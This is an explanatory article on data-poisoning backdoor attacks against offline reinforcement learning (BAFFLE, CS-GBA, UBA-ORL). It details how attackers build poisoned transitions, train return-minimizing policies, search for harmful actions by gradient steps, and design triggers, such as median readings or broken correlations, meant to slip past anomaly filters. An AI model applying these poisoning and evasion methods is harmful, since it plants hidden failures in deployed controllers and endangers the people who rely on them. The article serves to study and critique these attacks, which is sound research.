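# Triggered backdoors in conservative offline reinforcement learning: how poisoned datasets teach CQL, IQL and TD3+BC to fail on cue

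## Offline reinforcement learning and the triggered attack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. In the usual, online form, the program learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns a policy (a rule that turns what the program observes into what it does) from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no new interaction during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. A half-trained policy cannot experiment on patients, but treatment histories already record what physicians did and what happened next.

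A triggered backdoor exploits this reliance on records. An attacker alters part of the dataset so that the trained policy acts well under ordinary conditions but badly when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. Most of the direct evidence on such attacks comes from two studies conducted entirely in simulation, *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) and *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), each titled with the name of its attack.

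### A walking robot and its records

In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as it can. At each timestep the policy receives a state, here 17 numbers for the positions, angles and velocities of the robot's parts. It outputs an action, here six torques for the six hinges in the legs. The simulator returns the next state and a reward, a single number that grows with forward progress. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition, and an offline dataset is a list of transitions. The Walker2D dataset that Gong and colleagues poisoned holds a million of them. The behavior policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the recorded data. Whoever trains on the data may know nothing else about where it came from.

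The learner tries to earn a high return, the total reward over an episode. During training, most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A walking robot needs to look ahead because a violent lunge can earn a large reward at one timestep and make the robot fall a few timesteps later.

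The Q-function expresses this. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, so the lunge has a high reward and a low Q. The true Q-function is unknown, and the learner trains a neural network, the critic, to estimate it. Q-learning does so by using the fact that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what comes next. For every transition in the data it moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

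$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s' is the next state and a' ranges over the actions available there. Torques vary continuously and no program can list them all to find the maximum. Algorithms for robots therefore usually train a second network, the actor, to output actions with a high estimated Q. The actor is then the policy.

### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

The maximum in that target causes a problem because it ranges over all actions, but the dataset contains only a few of them for any given state. The critic's values for the others, called out-of-distribution actions, are extrapolations.

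Suppose that in some state the recorded torques are worth 100, and that five other torque settings, none of them in the data, are worth 80 each. The critic estimates those five at 50, 70, 80, 90 and 110. These estimates are right on average, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, 110, and so replaces an action worth 100 with one worth 80. The inflated estimate also enters the target for the preceding state, and the next round of updates repeats the selection one step further back.

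An online learner soon corrects its overestimate of an action because, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it tries the action in the environment and observes its actual value. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error persists. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and showed how much it harms learning. They trained pairs of agents on Hopper, a one-legged relative of Walker2D. Both agents in a pair used the same actor-critic algorithm and learned from the same data for a million timesteps, but only one chose the actions that generated the data. The other agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first agent stayed stable. Even when trained only on an expert's transitions,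 the offline agent soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, and failed to learn.

Simply forbidding the policy to depart from the data would solve the problem and defeat the purpose, since a policy that improves on the recorded behavior has to do something different from it. The algorithms at issue here allow some departure and restrain it in different ways:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, an approach that goes by the name of value pessimism.
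- TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the values alone and penalizes the actor for straying from the recorded action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for teaching because a single line of mathematics holds the whole compromise between following Q and staying near the data.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as their own remedy, has a generative model suggest actions that resemble recorded ones and picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value.
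- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are, then imitates recorded actions with more weight on the good ones.

All four methods distinguish actions that the data support from actions that the data do not, and they take the data as given. Zhao and colleagues point out that this assumes a benign dataset. If an attacker writes a bad action into the dataset, the methods' safeguards may count it as supported. How far they do so depends on how many such records there are and on what else the network treats as similar.

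### Two goals for one policy

Gong and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a single expression to minimize:

$$\min \sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\left[\pi(s), \pi_n(s)\right] + \sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\left[\pi(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)\right]$$

Here π is the poisoned policy, π_n is a normal policy that pursues a high return, and π_w is a weak policy trained to minimize return. The trigger is δ, s + δ is an observation that carries the trigger, and Dist is a distance between two distributions over actions. The left-hand sum is small when the poisoned policy behaves normally without the trigger. The right-hand sum is small when, on a triggered state, the poisoned policy does what the weak policy would do in the same state without the trigger. In Walker2D, a policy that meets both conditions walks competently until the trigger appears, then applies torques that ruin the gait.

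The two sums conflict because one network has to satisfy both. In Walker2D the trigger changes 3 of the 17 numbers in the state, so s and s + δ are similar inputs, but the network must respond to them in opposite ways. If it fails to distinguish them, either the trigger has little effect or the agent also takes the bad actions during ordinary walking.

The attacker also cannot minimize the expression directly, because that would require control of the training run. The attacker can only choose a set of records and hope that a learner whose own objective is a high return will end up near the minimum anyway. The expression is therefore best read as a statement of intent. It also measures resemblance to the weak policy, which can differ from the harm done. A small error in one torque may topple the robot, while a large error at a less sensitive moment may do no harm, so the experiments measure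 return.

Attackers can backdoor an image classifier by adding the trigger to some training records and changing their labels. The nearest equivalent for a reward-based learner would be to add the trigger and lower the reward. Gong and colleagues reject this method because it makes the recorded action less likely in the triggered state without making any bad action more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the critic values a full stride at 300, a slightly shorter stride at 290 and a torque that buckles the knee at 40. A lowered reward might bring the full stride down to 200 when the trigger is present, but the policy would then switch to the shorter stride and lose little value. The method is even weaker against TD3+BC, whose penalty for leaving the recorded action does not depend on the reward. A triggered record of a good stride therefore still teaches a good stride, however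 low its reward.

The attacker needs bad actions to put in the poisoned records, and BAFFLE takes them from the weak policy. Low-reward records in the dataset are a poor source, since a reasonable policy usually produced the data and a low reward may only reflect a difficult moment, such as pushing off from a standstill. Each poisoned record pairs a triggered state with a bad action and a raised reward, so training any reward-maximizing algorithm on these records tends to teach it the bad action when the trigger is present.

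### What the attacker can and cannot touch

A threat model lists the powers a study grants the attacker. In BAFFLE, the attacker can be anyone able to alter and publish a dataset, including the original provider or a later maintainer. The attacker needs no access to the environment and does not know which algorithm the victim will use. A developer downloads the data, trains a policy, tests it under ordinary conditions, sees nothing wrong and deploys it. The attacker then presents the trigger, for instance by putting a small sign on the road.

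Researchers in this field routinely share datasets publicly, which makes the data half of the threat model plausible. *Minari* (2026) describes a public hub with 338 reinforcement learning datasets and about 55 million recorded steps. Its scripts are also public, so anyone can regenerate a dataset or produce a variant. Gong and colleagues recommend that owners publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. A hash would expose a tampered copy from a third party, but it would not protect against a publisher who poisoned the original.

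Later studies vary the attacker's powers slightly. Zhao and colleagues give the attacker full access to the dataset and let it change the state, action and reward of up to about 5% of transitions, but not the victim's loss function, hyperparameters or environment. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker contributes trajectories to a dataset with many sources, which is closer to how a hospital network or a robotics consortium might pool its data.

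Showing the trigger at run time is the harder half of the attack. In the driving task, the trigger is a white patch in a corner of the camera image, which a physical object might imitate. In the robot tasks, it is a set of velocity readings, so the attacker has to insert false values into the policy's observations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) raises a related difficulty for real robots, where an attacker can manipulate only part of what the policy observes.

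Anyone with such access might do harm without a backdoor, by feeding the policy false readings. Gong and colleagues tested this by showing their triggers to agents trained on clean data. With the trigger on for one timestep in every 20, the clean agents lost an average of 3.3% of their performance, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned agents. This is good evidence that poisoned training, rather than the false reading itself, causes most of the loss. But the test covered only these triggers, and an attacker free to pick the most disruptive false reading at each moment might reduce a clean agent's performance by much more than 3.3%.

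### From online attacks to BAFFLE and CS-GBA

The first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning targeted online training. TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) planted backdoors in agents that play Atari games, using a small visual patch as the trigger. BackdooRL (2021) extended the attack to two-player competitive games, where an opponent triggers the backdoor with a sequence of legal moves. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) divides triggers into instant ones, such as a 3×3-pixel patch, and sequential ones, such as actions over four consecutive timesteps.

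These attacks require access to the environment or the training loop. In SleeperNets, a more recent online attack, the attacker reads each completed training trajectory and alters selected states and rewards before the policy update. Someone who can only edit a file before training starts has no such access, and gets no feedback on how the poison is working. But the attacker does gain one advantage offline, which is that the learner can't correct a false reward by trying the action. An online learner that met the trigger during training could try the recommended bad action and see its real, low reward, whereas an offline learner has only the false reward as evidence about that action. Ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data because of the same lack of correction.

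Gong and colleagues first released BAFFLE in 2022 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They present it as the first study of data poisoning and backdoors in offline reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues credit it as the first to expose dataset-level backdoors. The conference reviewers accepted the threat model as new but called the technical novelty shallow, because the idea of a return-minimizing agent came from BackdooRL. Gong and colleagues acknowledged borrowing the idea but replied that the two attacks insert the backdoor differently. BackdooRL uses imitation learning, while BAFFLE relies on whatever algorithm the victim runs. When Gong and colleagues tried imitation learning in their own setting, performance without the trigger fell by about 43% in Walker2D.

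The reviewers also complained that BAFFLE picks the records to poison at random. CS-GBA, released in January 2026, instead ranks transitions by temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target, and poisons those with the largest gaps. It also replaces BAFFLE's trigger and source of bad actions with versions meant to get past pessimistic learners such as CQL. It works with a poison fraction (the share of the dataset that is poisoned) of 5%, half of BAFFLE's 10%. Zhao and colleagues also count an attack called BadRL among the leading offline methods, but Wang and colleagues class it as online. The CS-GBA experiments compare against BAFFLE alone.

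UBA-ORL, from September 2026, keeps BAFFLE's record format and adds camouflage trajectories, which combine the same trigger with good actions and equally high rewards to suppress the backdoor. The attacker later invokes a privacy rule to ask the data provider to delete these trajectories, and their removal strengthens the backdoor.

### Tasks and measures

Gong and colleagues ran nine offline algorithms, including CQL, IQL, BCQ and TD3+BC, on four tasks. Three of the tasks require moving forward as fast as possible. Hopper has a one-legged robot that hops, Half-Cheetah a two-dimensional runner that sprints, and Walker2D a two-legged robot that walks. In Carla-Lane, the policy steers a simulated car from a camera image and has to stay in its lane without hitting other vehicles. The datasets come from *D4RL* (2020), a standard benchmark collection for offline learning.

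| Task | Dataset | Observation | Numbers in an action | Transitions | Best clean agent | Worst weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | hopper-medium-expert | 11 numbers | 3 | 2,000,000 | 3559 | 252 |
| Half-Cheetah | halfcheetah-medium | 17 numbers | 6 | 1,000,000 | 4706 | −374 |
| Walker2D | walker2d-medium | 17 numbers | 6 | 1,000,000 | 3596 | 137 |
| Carla-Lane | carla-lane | 48×48 color image | 2 | 100,000 | 440 | −143 |

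For each task, the last two columns give the average returns of the best of nine agents trained normally on clean data and the worst of the agents trained to minimize return.

Zhao and colleagues attacked CQL, IQL and BCQ, but not TD3+BC, on the three robot tasks. For Hopper they used the medium dataset, without the expert half, so the two studies' Hopper returns are not directly comparable.

A poisoned policy's clean return is its total reward per episode when no trigger appears. Its triggered return is the same total when the trigger appears on a stated schedule, for example for one timestep in every ten. A successful attack makes triggered return low while keeping clean return high. Gong and colleagues average both over 100 test episodes and, as is usual in testing, do not discount.

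Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, since 400 is excellent in Carla-Lane and dreadful in Half-Cheetah. BAFFLE therefore rescales each return by subtracting the task's minimum (the worst weak agent) and dividing by the distance between the minimum and the maximum (the best clean agent). The normalized drop is the relative change between the two rescaled values. When one writes this out the maximum cancels, which leaves

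$$\text{drop} = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{min}}}$$

For Walker2D with CQL and a trigger every ten timesteps, return falls by 1210, from 3507 to 2297. The worst weak agent's return is 137, which is 3370 below 3507, so the relative drop is 1210 / 3370, or 35.9%. A drop of 100% would mean that the trigger had made the policy as bad as that agent.

The baseline in this formula is the poisoned policy's own clean return, so the drop excludes any damage the poison does to ordinary behavior. The drop could be small or large even if poisoning had already badly degraded the policy, so it means little without the clean return.

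Subtracting the minimum changes little in Walker2D, where the plain ratio 1210 / 3507 gives 34.5%. It changes much more in Carla-Lane, where the minimum is −143. TD3+BC falls there from 49 to 21, a loss of 57% as a plain ratio but 14.6% by BAFFLE's formula. Zhao and colleagues report raw returns instead, which they call clean reward and attack reward. Wang and colleagues state that their measure of performance drop matches BAFFLE's, but their formula divides by the no-trigger return without subtracting a minimum, so the two studies' percentages are on different scales.

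## Where the bad actions come from

Each poisoned record must contain an action that does harm in the state the record describes. At BAFFLE's poison fraction of 10%, the attacker has to find 100,000 such actions for Walker2D, and under the threat model it has no simulator to test them in.

### Why the dataset is a poor source

Average scores for the D4RL datasets support the view of Gong and colleagues that low-reward records are a poor source of bad actions. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) reports that the behavior recorded in version 2 of the datasets averages 40.6 in halfcheetah-medium, 61.9 in walker2d-medium and 64.8 in hopper-medium-expert.

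Falls are also rare. Recorded walker2d-medium episodes last 840 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000 (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). A million transitions therefore make up about 1,200 episodes, with at most one fall each. Taking the last ten actions before every fall would give the attacker at most about 12,000 actions, and many of those would be harmless because a robot that is already toppling will go down whatever it does.

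Reward is also a poor guide to which actions do harm. In Hopper, the reward at each step is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{upright}] + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2$$

which is 1 for staying up, plus forward speed, minus a small charge for the torques τ. Forward speed depends mostly on how fast the robot was already moving. With invented numbers, a perfect push-off from a standstill at speed 0.1 earns about 1.1, while a torque that catches the foot at speed 3 earns about 4 and brings the robot down ten steps later. Sorting by reward selects the push-off and misses the stumble. Sorting by estimated Q would be better, but it would still find only the worst things a competent policy did, in whichever states it happened to do them.

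### Training a policy to fail

BAFFLE trains a policy that can supply a bad action for any state. The attacker takes an existing offline algorithm, reverses its objective so that it minimizes return, and runs it on the clean dataset. The attacker then picks records at random, replaces each recorded action with the weak policy's output for the untriggered state, and finally adds the trigger to the state.

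The simplest way to reverse the objective is to change the sign of every reward. The critic's estimate, call it $\tilde Q$, then moves toward $-r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s', a')$. Setting $Q_w = -\tilde Q$ puts this back in terms of the true reward, and the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_w(s', a')$$

An ordinary critic estimates an action's value as if the policy will act well from the next step on. The weak policy's critic estimates it as if the policy will keep acting as badly as it can, so the weak policy chooses actions that do the most harm when more bad actions follow. These may be the wrong actions for a trigger that lasts one step, because the poisoned policy returns to normal walking right afterward. A torque that starts a slow lean would do serious harm if the robot kept leaning, but might do very little if the next action corrected it.

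Gong and colleagues argue that the return-minimizing policy has to be trained offline. A robot that learns online to minimize return learns to fall over at the start, so it never sees the mid-stride states that fill the dataset. This is a good reason to prefer offline training here, because the poisoned records come from all parts of the gait. But they go too far in saying that the idea cannot be applied online at all, since the attack they took it from applied it online.

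They trained several agents this way and selected the one with the lowest return. Measuring return requires running test episodes in the simulator, so an attacker with only the data file would have to choose an algorithm without knowing how badly its policy fails.

### The debt to BackdooRL

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, needed an agent that loses quickly. Their victims play games such as sumo and a race to a finish line. The opponent can make the triggering move briefly and then play on, because the victim's network has a memory. That memory fades, so the victim has to lose before the trigger is forgotten.

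Standing still is a slow way to lose. In one of the races, a motionless agent blocks the opponent's path. Wang and colleagues therefore held the opponent's policy fixed and trained an agent by online reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t (c - R_t)$$

where R is the game's normal reward and c is a negative constant that penalizes every additional step. These agents lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. The method was itself an adaptation of an earlier attack by Gleave and colleagues, who trained an agent to beat one fixed opponent.

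BAFFLE still minimizes reward but drops the constant. Hopper and Walker2D work without it because flipping the reward's sign turns the bonus for staying upright into a penalty, which the weak policy can escape by falling and ending the episode. Half-Cheetah episodes never end early, so there the weak policy can only lower the reward it gets at each step.

This borrowed step prompted the conference reviewers' objection about novelty. Gong and colleagues replied that BAFFLE inserts the backdoor differently and works in a different setting. BackdooRL can collect trajectories from an unlimited number of games, while BAFFLE has a limited set of records and has to manipulate rewards to make them work. Both answers are fair, but they concern how the backdoor gets into the policy. The reviewers were right that the source of the bad actions was not new. BAFFLE's contribution at this step was to show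 that a fixed dataset is enough to train the failing agent.

### Are these the worst actions?

Gong and colleagues explicitly assume that the weak policy's action is the worst possible one, but there are reasons to doubt this.

A conservative learner avoids unrecorded actions whatever reward it receives. Li and colleagues proved, for several pessimistic algorithms, that this acts approximately as a constraint on the policy. Given negated rewards, such a learner solves

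$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

It finds the worst policy that the data support, and when the data come from a competent walker, that policy may walk quite well.

The proof does not cover CQL or IQL, but Li and colleagues tested both. On hopper-medium-expert with every reward negated, CQL kept the robot upright for an average of 902 of 1,000 steps and IQL for 883. With the true rewards, CQL kept it upright for 801. The effect was weaker on walker2d-medium, where the robot stayed upright for 739 steps with IQL and 322 with CQL when the rewards were negated.

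These experiments favor survival because Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls and tuned each algorithm's settings for the best true score. BAFFLE's attacker has no reason to do either. Li and colleagues point out that falling counts as supported behavior when the falls stay in the data. Negated rewards also make falling attractive, because it ends the penalty for being upright. This probably explains why BAFFLE's weak agents fail so badly.

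How the attacker reverses the objective could also greatly affect how far the weak policy strays from the data. If the attacker negates the rewards, CQL's pessimism still steers the policy away from unrecorded actions. If the attacker leaves the critic's training alone and makes the actor seek low values, the pessimism steers the policy toward unrecorded actions, because CQL lowers their values. Gong and colleagues say only that they change the objective to minimize return, while Zhao and colleagues describe BAFFLE's method as an inverted actor loss.

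The scores can be compared with those of a policy that acts at random. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists D4RL's random reference scores for the three robot tasks, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives the same values. For Carla-Lane, the raw and normalized results in *D4RL* imply a random score of about −1. The last column of the table shows the scores *D4RL* reports for offline SAC, an online actor-critic algorithm trained to maximize return on the fixed dataset without any of the safeguards described earlier.

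| Task | Random actions | BAFFLE's weak agent | Best clean agent | Offline SAC, trained to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20 | 252 | 3559 | 33 |
| Half-Cheetah | −280 | −374 | 4706 | −809 |
| Walker2D | 2 | 137 | 3596 | 44 |
| Carla-Lane | about −1 | −143 | 440 | −0.3 |

In Hopper and Walker2D, the weak agents score higher than random torques. The weak Hopper agent scores 252, far above both the reference score of −20 and the average of about 18 in D4RL's random Hopper dataset. The −20 looks oddly low for a task that gives a reward of 1 for every upright step. Robots in the random datasets fall after about 20 steps, while a score of 252 corresponds to about 70 steps at the best clean agent's rate of roughly 3.6 points a step.

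The weak Half-Cheetah agent scores slightly below a random policy. At each step, the task subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques from the reward. Six torques at their limits of ±1 lose 0.6 a step, or 600 over an episode, so an agent could score −374 by thrashing on the spot. Gong and colleagues say that an ideal weak agent in this task would run backward as fast as possible. Theirs falls far short of that, and in all three robot tasks the weak agent scores higher than an offline SAC agent trained to maximize reward. Only in Carla-Lane is the weak agent clearly worse than both the random policy and the SAC agent.

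So the weak policies are not the worst possible. The minimum in BAFFLE's normalized drop is therefore not a lower bound, and the drop can exceed 100%.

These scores don't show that the attacker should use random actions instead. They measure whole episodes that start from standing, while a poisoned record uses only one action, in the middle of a stride. Twenty random torques in a row may make a robot fall even if it could recover from any one of them. Random actions also make poor training examples, because a learner that imitates them will tend toward their average, which is close to zero torque. The weak policy produces similar actions in similar states, which a network can learn.

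A direct test would be easy in a simulator. One could place the robot in a recorded state, apply one candidate action, hand control back to a good policy and measure the lost return. Neither BAFFLE nor CS-GBA includes this test or a comparison with random actions, so it is unknown how much worse a single action could be.

### CS-GBA's search from the recorded action

Zhao and colleagues get their bad actions without training a weak policy. They train a proxy critic, a Q-network of the attacker's own, on the clean data in the ordinary way. For each record to be poisoned, they start from the recorded action and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

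$$\tilde a \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{A}}\left(a - \eta\, \nabla_a Q_{\text{proxy}}(s, a)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ gives the change in estimated value per unit change in each torque, η sets the step size, and the projection brings any torque that exceeds its limit back into the permitted range. Suppose an action has two torques, recorded as (0.6, −0.2), with a gradient of (3, −4) and η = 0.05. The step reduces the first torque by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.2, which gives (0.45, 0) and lowers the estimated value by about 1.25. The next step starts from this new action with a new gradient.

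The proxy critic assumes good behavior after the current step. In principle, this makes it better suited to a one-step trigger than the weak policy's critic, because the search is for an action that does lasting damage even if the robot then tries to recover.

Zhao and colleagues take only a few gradient steps so that a conservative learner will treat the resulting actions as supported by the data. They expect CQL to suppress the more extreme actions of a weak policy. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, then K steps with step size η move the action by at most KηG. But Zhao and colleagues don't report K or η, so we can't tell how far their poisoned actions lie from the recorded ones.

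An action close to the recorded one can still be out of distribution. Suppose that in some state the recorded hip and knee torques always rise and fall together. An action that raises both by 0.5 may be common in the data, while one that raises the hip torque by 0.2 and lowers the knee torque by 0.2 may never occur. The second action is closer to the recorded one, and the search does not exclude it.

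The critic is also least reliable away from the data. The search for bad actions tends to select those whose values the critic underestimates, some of which may be harmless, just as an ordinary offline learner tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. The problem would be worse if the proxy were itself a CQL critic, because CQL is designed to assign lower values to actions unlike those recorded, so minimizing the value would lead the search out of the data. Zhao and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind their proxy, and their paper is inconsistent about which state to evaluate it at. The equation uses the triggered state, which appears rarely or never in a clean critic's training data, while the pseudocode uses the original state, which is the safer choice.

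### Reversed objective against gradient search

Zhao and colleagues compared the two sources of bad actions in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest. They attacked CQL in every case, using CS-GBA's trigger, its choice of records and its 5% poison fraction. Each cell in the table lists the return for the reversed objective, then the return for gradient search.

| Trigger schedule | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
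|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean return) | 3284 / 3430 | 4712 / 4726 | 997 / 1941 |
| One step in every 10 | 994 / 452 | 2281 / 2873 | 33 / 33 |
| One step in every 20 | 2802 / 3166 | 3671 / 3669 | 988 / 1377 |
| One step in every 50 | 3048 / 3176 | 4356 / 4266 | 1060 / 1930 |
| 5 steps in a row | 3122 / 1973 | 4690 / 4642 | 855 / 1314 |
| 10 steps in a row | 2640 / 1769 | 4667 / 4534 | 811 / 1236 |
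| 20 steps in a row | 2202 / 1791 | 4595 / 4371 | 826 / 1256 |

The two methods are nearly even on triggered return alone. Gradient search gives the lower return in nine of the eighteen comparisons, the reversed objective in eight, and they tie in one. In Walker2D, gradient search does much more damage when the trigger appears every 10 steps, but the reversed objective does more when it appears every 20. In Half-Cheetah, the reversed objective does clearly more damage when the trigger appears every 10 steps and less, mostly by small margins, on the other schedules.

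Gradient search does more damage than the reversed objective in sixteen of the eighteen cases when damage is measured as the share of its own clean return that each policy loses. Hopper accounts for most of the difference between the two counts. With the trigger at every 20 steps, the Hopper policy poisoned by the reversed objective has the lower return, 988 against 1377, but it earned only 997 without the trigger and so lost about 1%. The gradient-search policy lost 29%. A developer who tested the reversed-objective policy before deployment would also have seen it perform at about half the level of the gradient-search policy.

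It is less certain that the reversed objective caused the low clean return. Zhao and colleagues found clean Hopper returns of 978 when they changed only the trigger and 937 when they changed only the poison fraction, both with gradient-search actions. These two changes and the reversed objective all led to almost the same return. Each change may push CQL past the same breaking point, or CQL may settle at one of two return levels on this dataset, depending on the training run. Repeated runs could distinguish these explanations, but the published tables give single values with no measure of spread.

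The other tasks provide little evidence that the reversed objective lowers clean return. Zhao and colleagues write that it sacrifices stability and clean performance for its advantage in some Half-Cheetah settings, but the clean returns there are 4712 and 4726, a difference of 0.3%.

The results also don't follow the difference between the two critics. The weak policy is optimized for continued sabotage, so it should do relatively well when the trigger lasts several steps, and gradient search when it lasts one. In Walker2D, however, gradient search has its largest relative advantage with five consecutive triggered steps, removing 42% of clean return compared with 5% for the reversed objective. In Half-Cheetah, the reversed objective's only clear win comes with one-step triggers. Something other than the planning horizon must determine which actions work, possibly how completely CQL learns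 each kind. The ablation cannot settle this because it records only returns, and a high triggered return could mean that the policy took the intended action and recovered, or that it never learned the action.

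## Choosing a trigger the network can tell from ordinary states

Poisoned records can teach a network to act badly on cue only if the network can tell triggered states from ordinary ones. The easiest way to ensure this is to set a reading to a value that never occurs in ordinary states. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a framework for backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, includes such triggers. One sets a reading to 100 in CartPole, a game in which a moving cart balances a pole. No ordinary state contains that value, but anyone who plots the range of each reading will notice it.

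*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) proposes triggers that fit the environment's normal data, on the hypothesis that they are harder to detect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes such triggers as staying within the distribution a defender would expect but relying on conditions that almost never arise naturally. The attacker therefore needs values that are each plausible but form a combination rare enough for the network to learn as a separate condition.

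### Three medians, a white patch and one high reading

In the robot tasks, Gong and colleagues replace three velocity readings, all for one part of the robot, with their median values in the clean dataset. They chose medians to make the trigger hard to notice. The trigger overwrites these readings rather than adding to them, although the notation s + δ suggests addition. It leaves the other 8 numbers in the state (in Hopper) or 14 (in Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) unchanged. In Carla-Lane, the trigger is a white patch of 4×4 pixels in the top-left corner of the 48×48 image, covering 0.7% of it.

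CS-GBA changes a single reading. Zhao and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, for every pair of readings in the clean dataset. They pick a reading that correlates strongly with others and set it to its 95th percentile, a value that only 5% of records exceed, while leaving the correlated readings unchanged. For example, if a robot's hip and knee velocities normally rise and fall together, the triggered state might show a fast hip and a still knee. A filter that checks each reading separately would not detect this.

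*TooBadRL* (2025) distinguishes triggers that an attacker fixes by hand from triggers that an attacker optimizes against a particular agent. BAFFLE's triggers are fixed by hand. CS-GBA derives its trigger from the dataset's statistics, also without optimizing it against an agent.

Both attacks write the same numbers into every poisoned record. Simulated velocities rarely repeat to the last digit, so a script that counts repeated values might immediately expose 100,000 copies of one median. Neither study reports such a check. Zhao and colleagues claim that their trigger evades anomaly filters, but they do not run a filter on it.

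### Counting the clean records that look triggered

What the network learns about the trigger depends less on the poison fraction than on the mix of records that resemble a triggered state. The local poison share is the share of poisoned records among those the network treats as similar to a triggered state:

$$\text{local poison share} = \frac{\text{poisoned records}}{\text{poisoned records} + \text{clean records that look triggered}}$$

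Suppose a dataset has 100,000 poisoned records and 900,000 clean ones, and the trigger sets three readings to their medians. Suppose also that the network treats a state as triggered when all three readings lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Each reading falls in that range in 10% of clean records. If the readings are independent, all three do so in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of clean records, which is 900 records. Poisoned records then make up about 99% of the records the network treats as triggered.

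If the network can distinguish a reading from the median only when it lies more than 25 percentile points away, half the clean records match the trigger on each reading and an eighth match on all three. That makes 112,500 clean records look triggered and brings the local share to 47%. Good and bad actions then appear about equally often in states the network cannot tell apart. The network may learn the bad action poorly, or learn it and also use it during ordinary walking.

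Readings from one robot depend on one another. The last two columns of the table show the extreme case where the three readings always rise and fall together, so a record that matches on one reading matches on all three.

| Distance from the median that still looks triggered | Clean look-alikes, independent readings | Local share | Clean look-alikes, readings in lockstep | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
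| 5 points | 900 | 99% | 90,000 | 53% |
| 10 points | 7,200 | 93% | 180,000 | 36% |
| 25 points | 112,500 | 47% | 450,000 | 18% |

Dependence between readings can also help the attacker. If two joints swing a quarter of a cycle apart, one passes through its median speed just as the other reaches its peak. The two medians then never occur together, so a trigger that combines them would be very rare even though each value is ordinary on its own. The correlation between these readings would be about zero, so CS-GBA's search would not find them.

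The gait therefore determines whether BAFFLE's medians are a rare or common combination. Gong and colleagues do not report how many clean records come close to the trigger, although anyone could count them in the public datasets. That count would still leave the width of the band unknown, because the width is set during training and can narrow if enough records near the boundary give conflicting evidence about the right action.

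### What breaking a correlation adds

A single reading at its 95th percentile is a weak trigger. With CS-GBA's poison fraction of 5%, a million records contain 50,000 poisoned and 950,000 clean ones. The range within 5 percentile points of the trigger value includes the top tenth of the clean records, or 95,000, so poisoned records make up 34% of the data in that range.

Correlation between readings can raise the local share a great deal. Suppose the attacker picks records at random, and the first and second readings are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. About 5,000 poisoned records then have a second reading within 5 points of its median. Only about 170 clean records combine a second reading in that range with a first reading in the top tenth, so the local share is 97%. If the two readings were unrelated, 9,500 clean records would have that combination, and the share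 would remain 34%.

In another 5,000 poisoned records, the second reading is already in the top tenth of its values. A high first reading is normal there, and about 65,000 clean records show the same combination. The local share of poisoned records falls to 7%, so the trigger hardly distinguishes these states from ordinary ones. CS-GBA does not pick its records at random, so its real shares will differ. But any trigger of this design should work better in some parts of a stride than in others, and an attacker who shows it on a fixed schedule will sometimes show it when the resulting combination is normal. Zhao and colleagues describe the readings as physically mutually exclusive, but a correlation cannot establish that.

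### Median values against the rare combination

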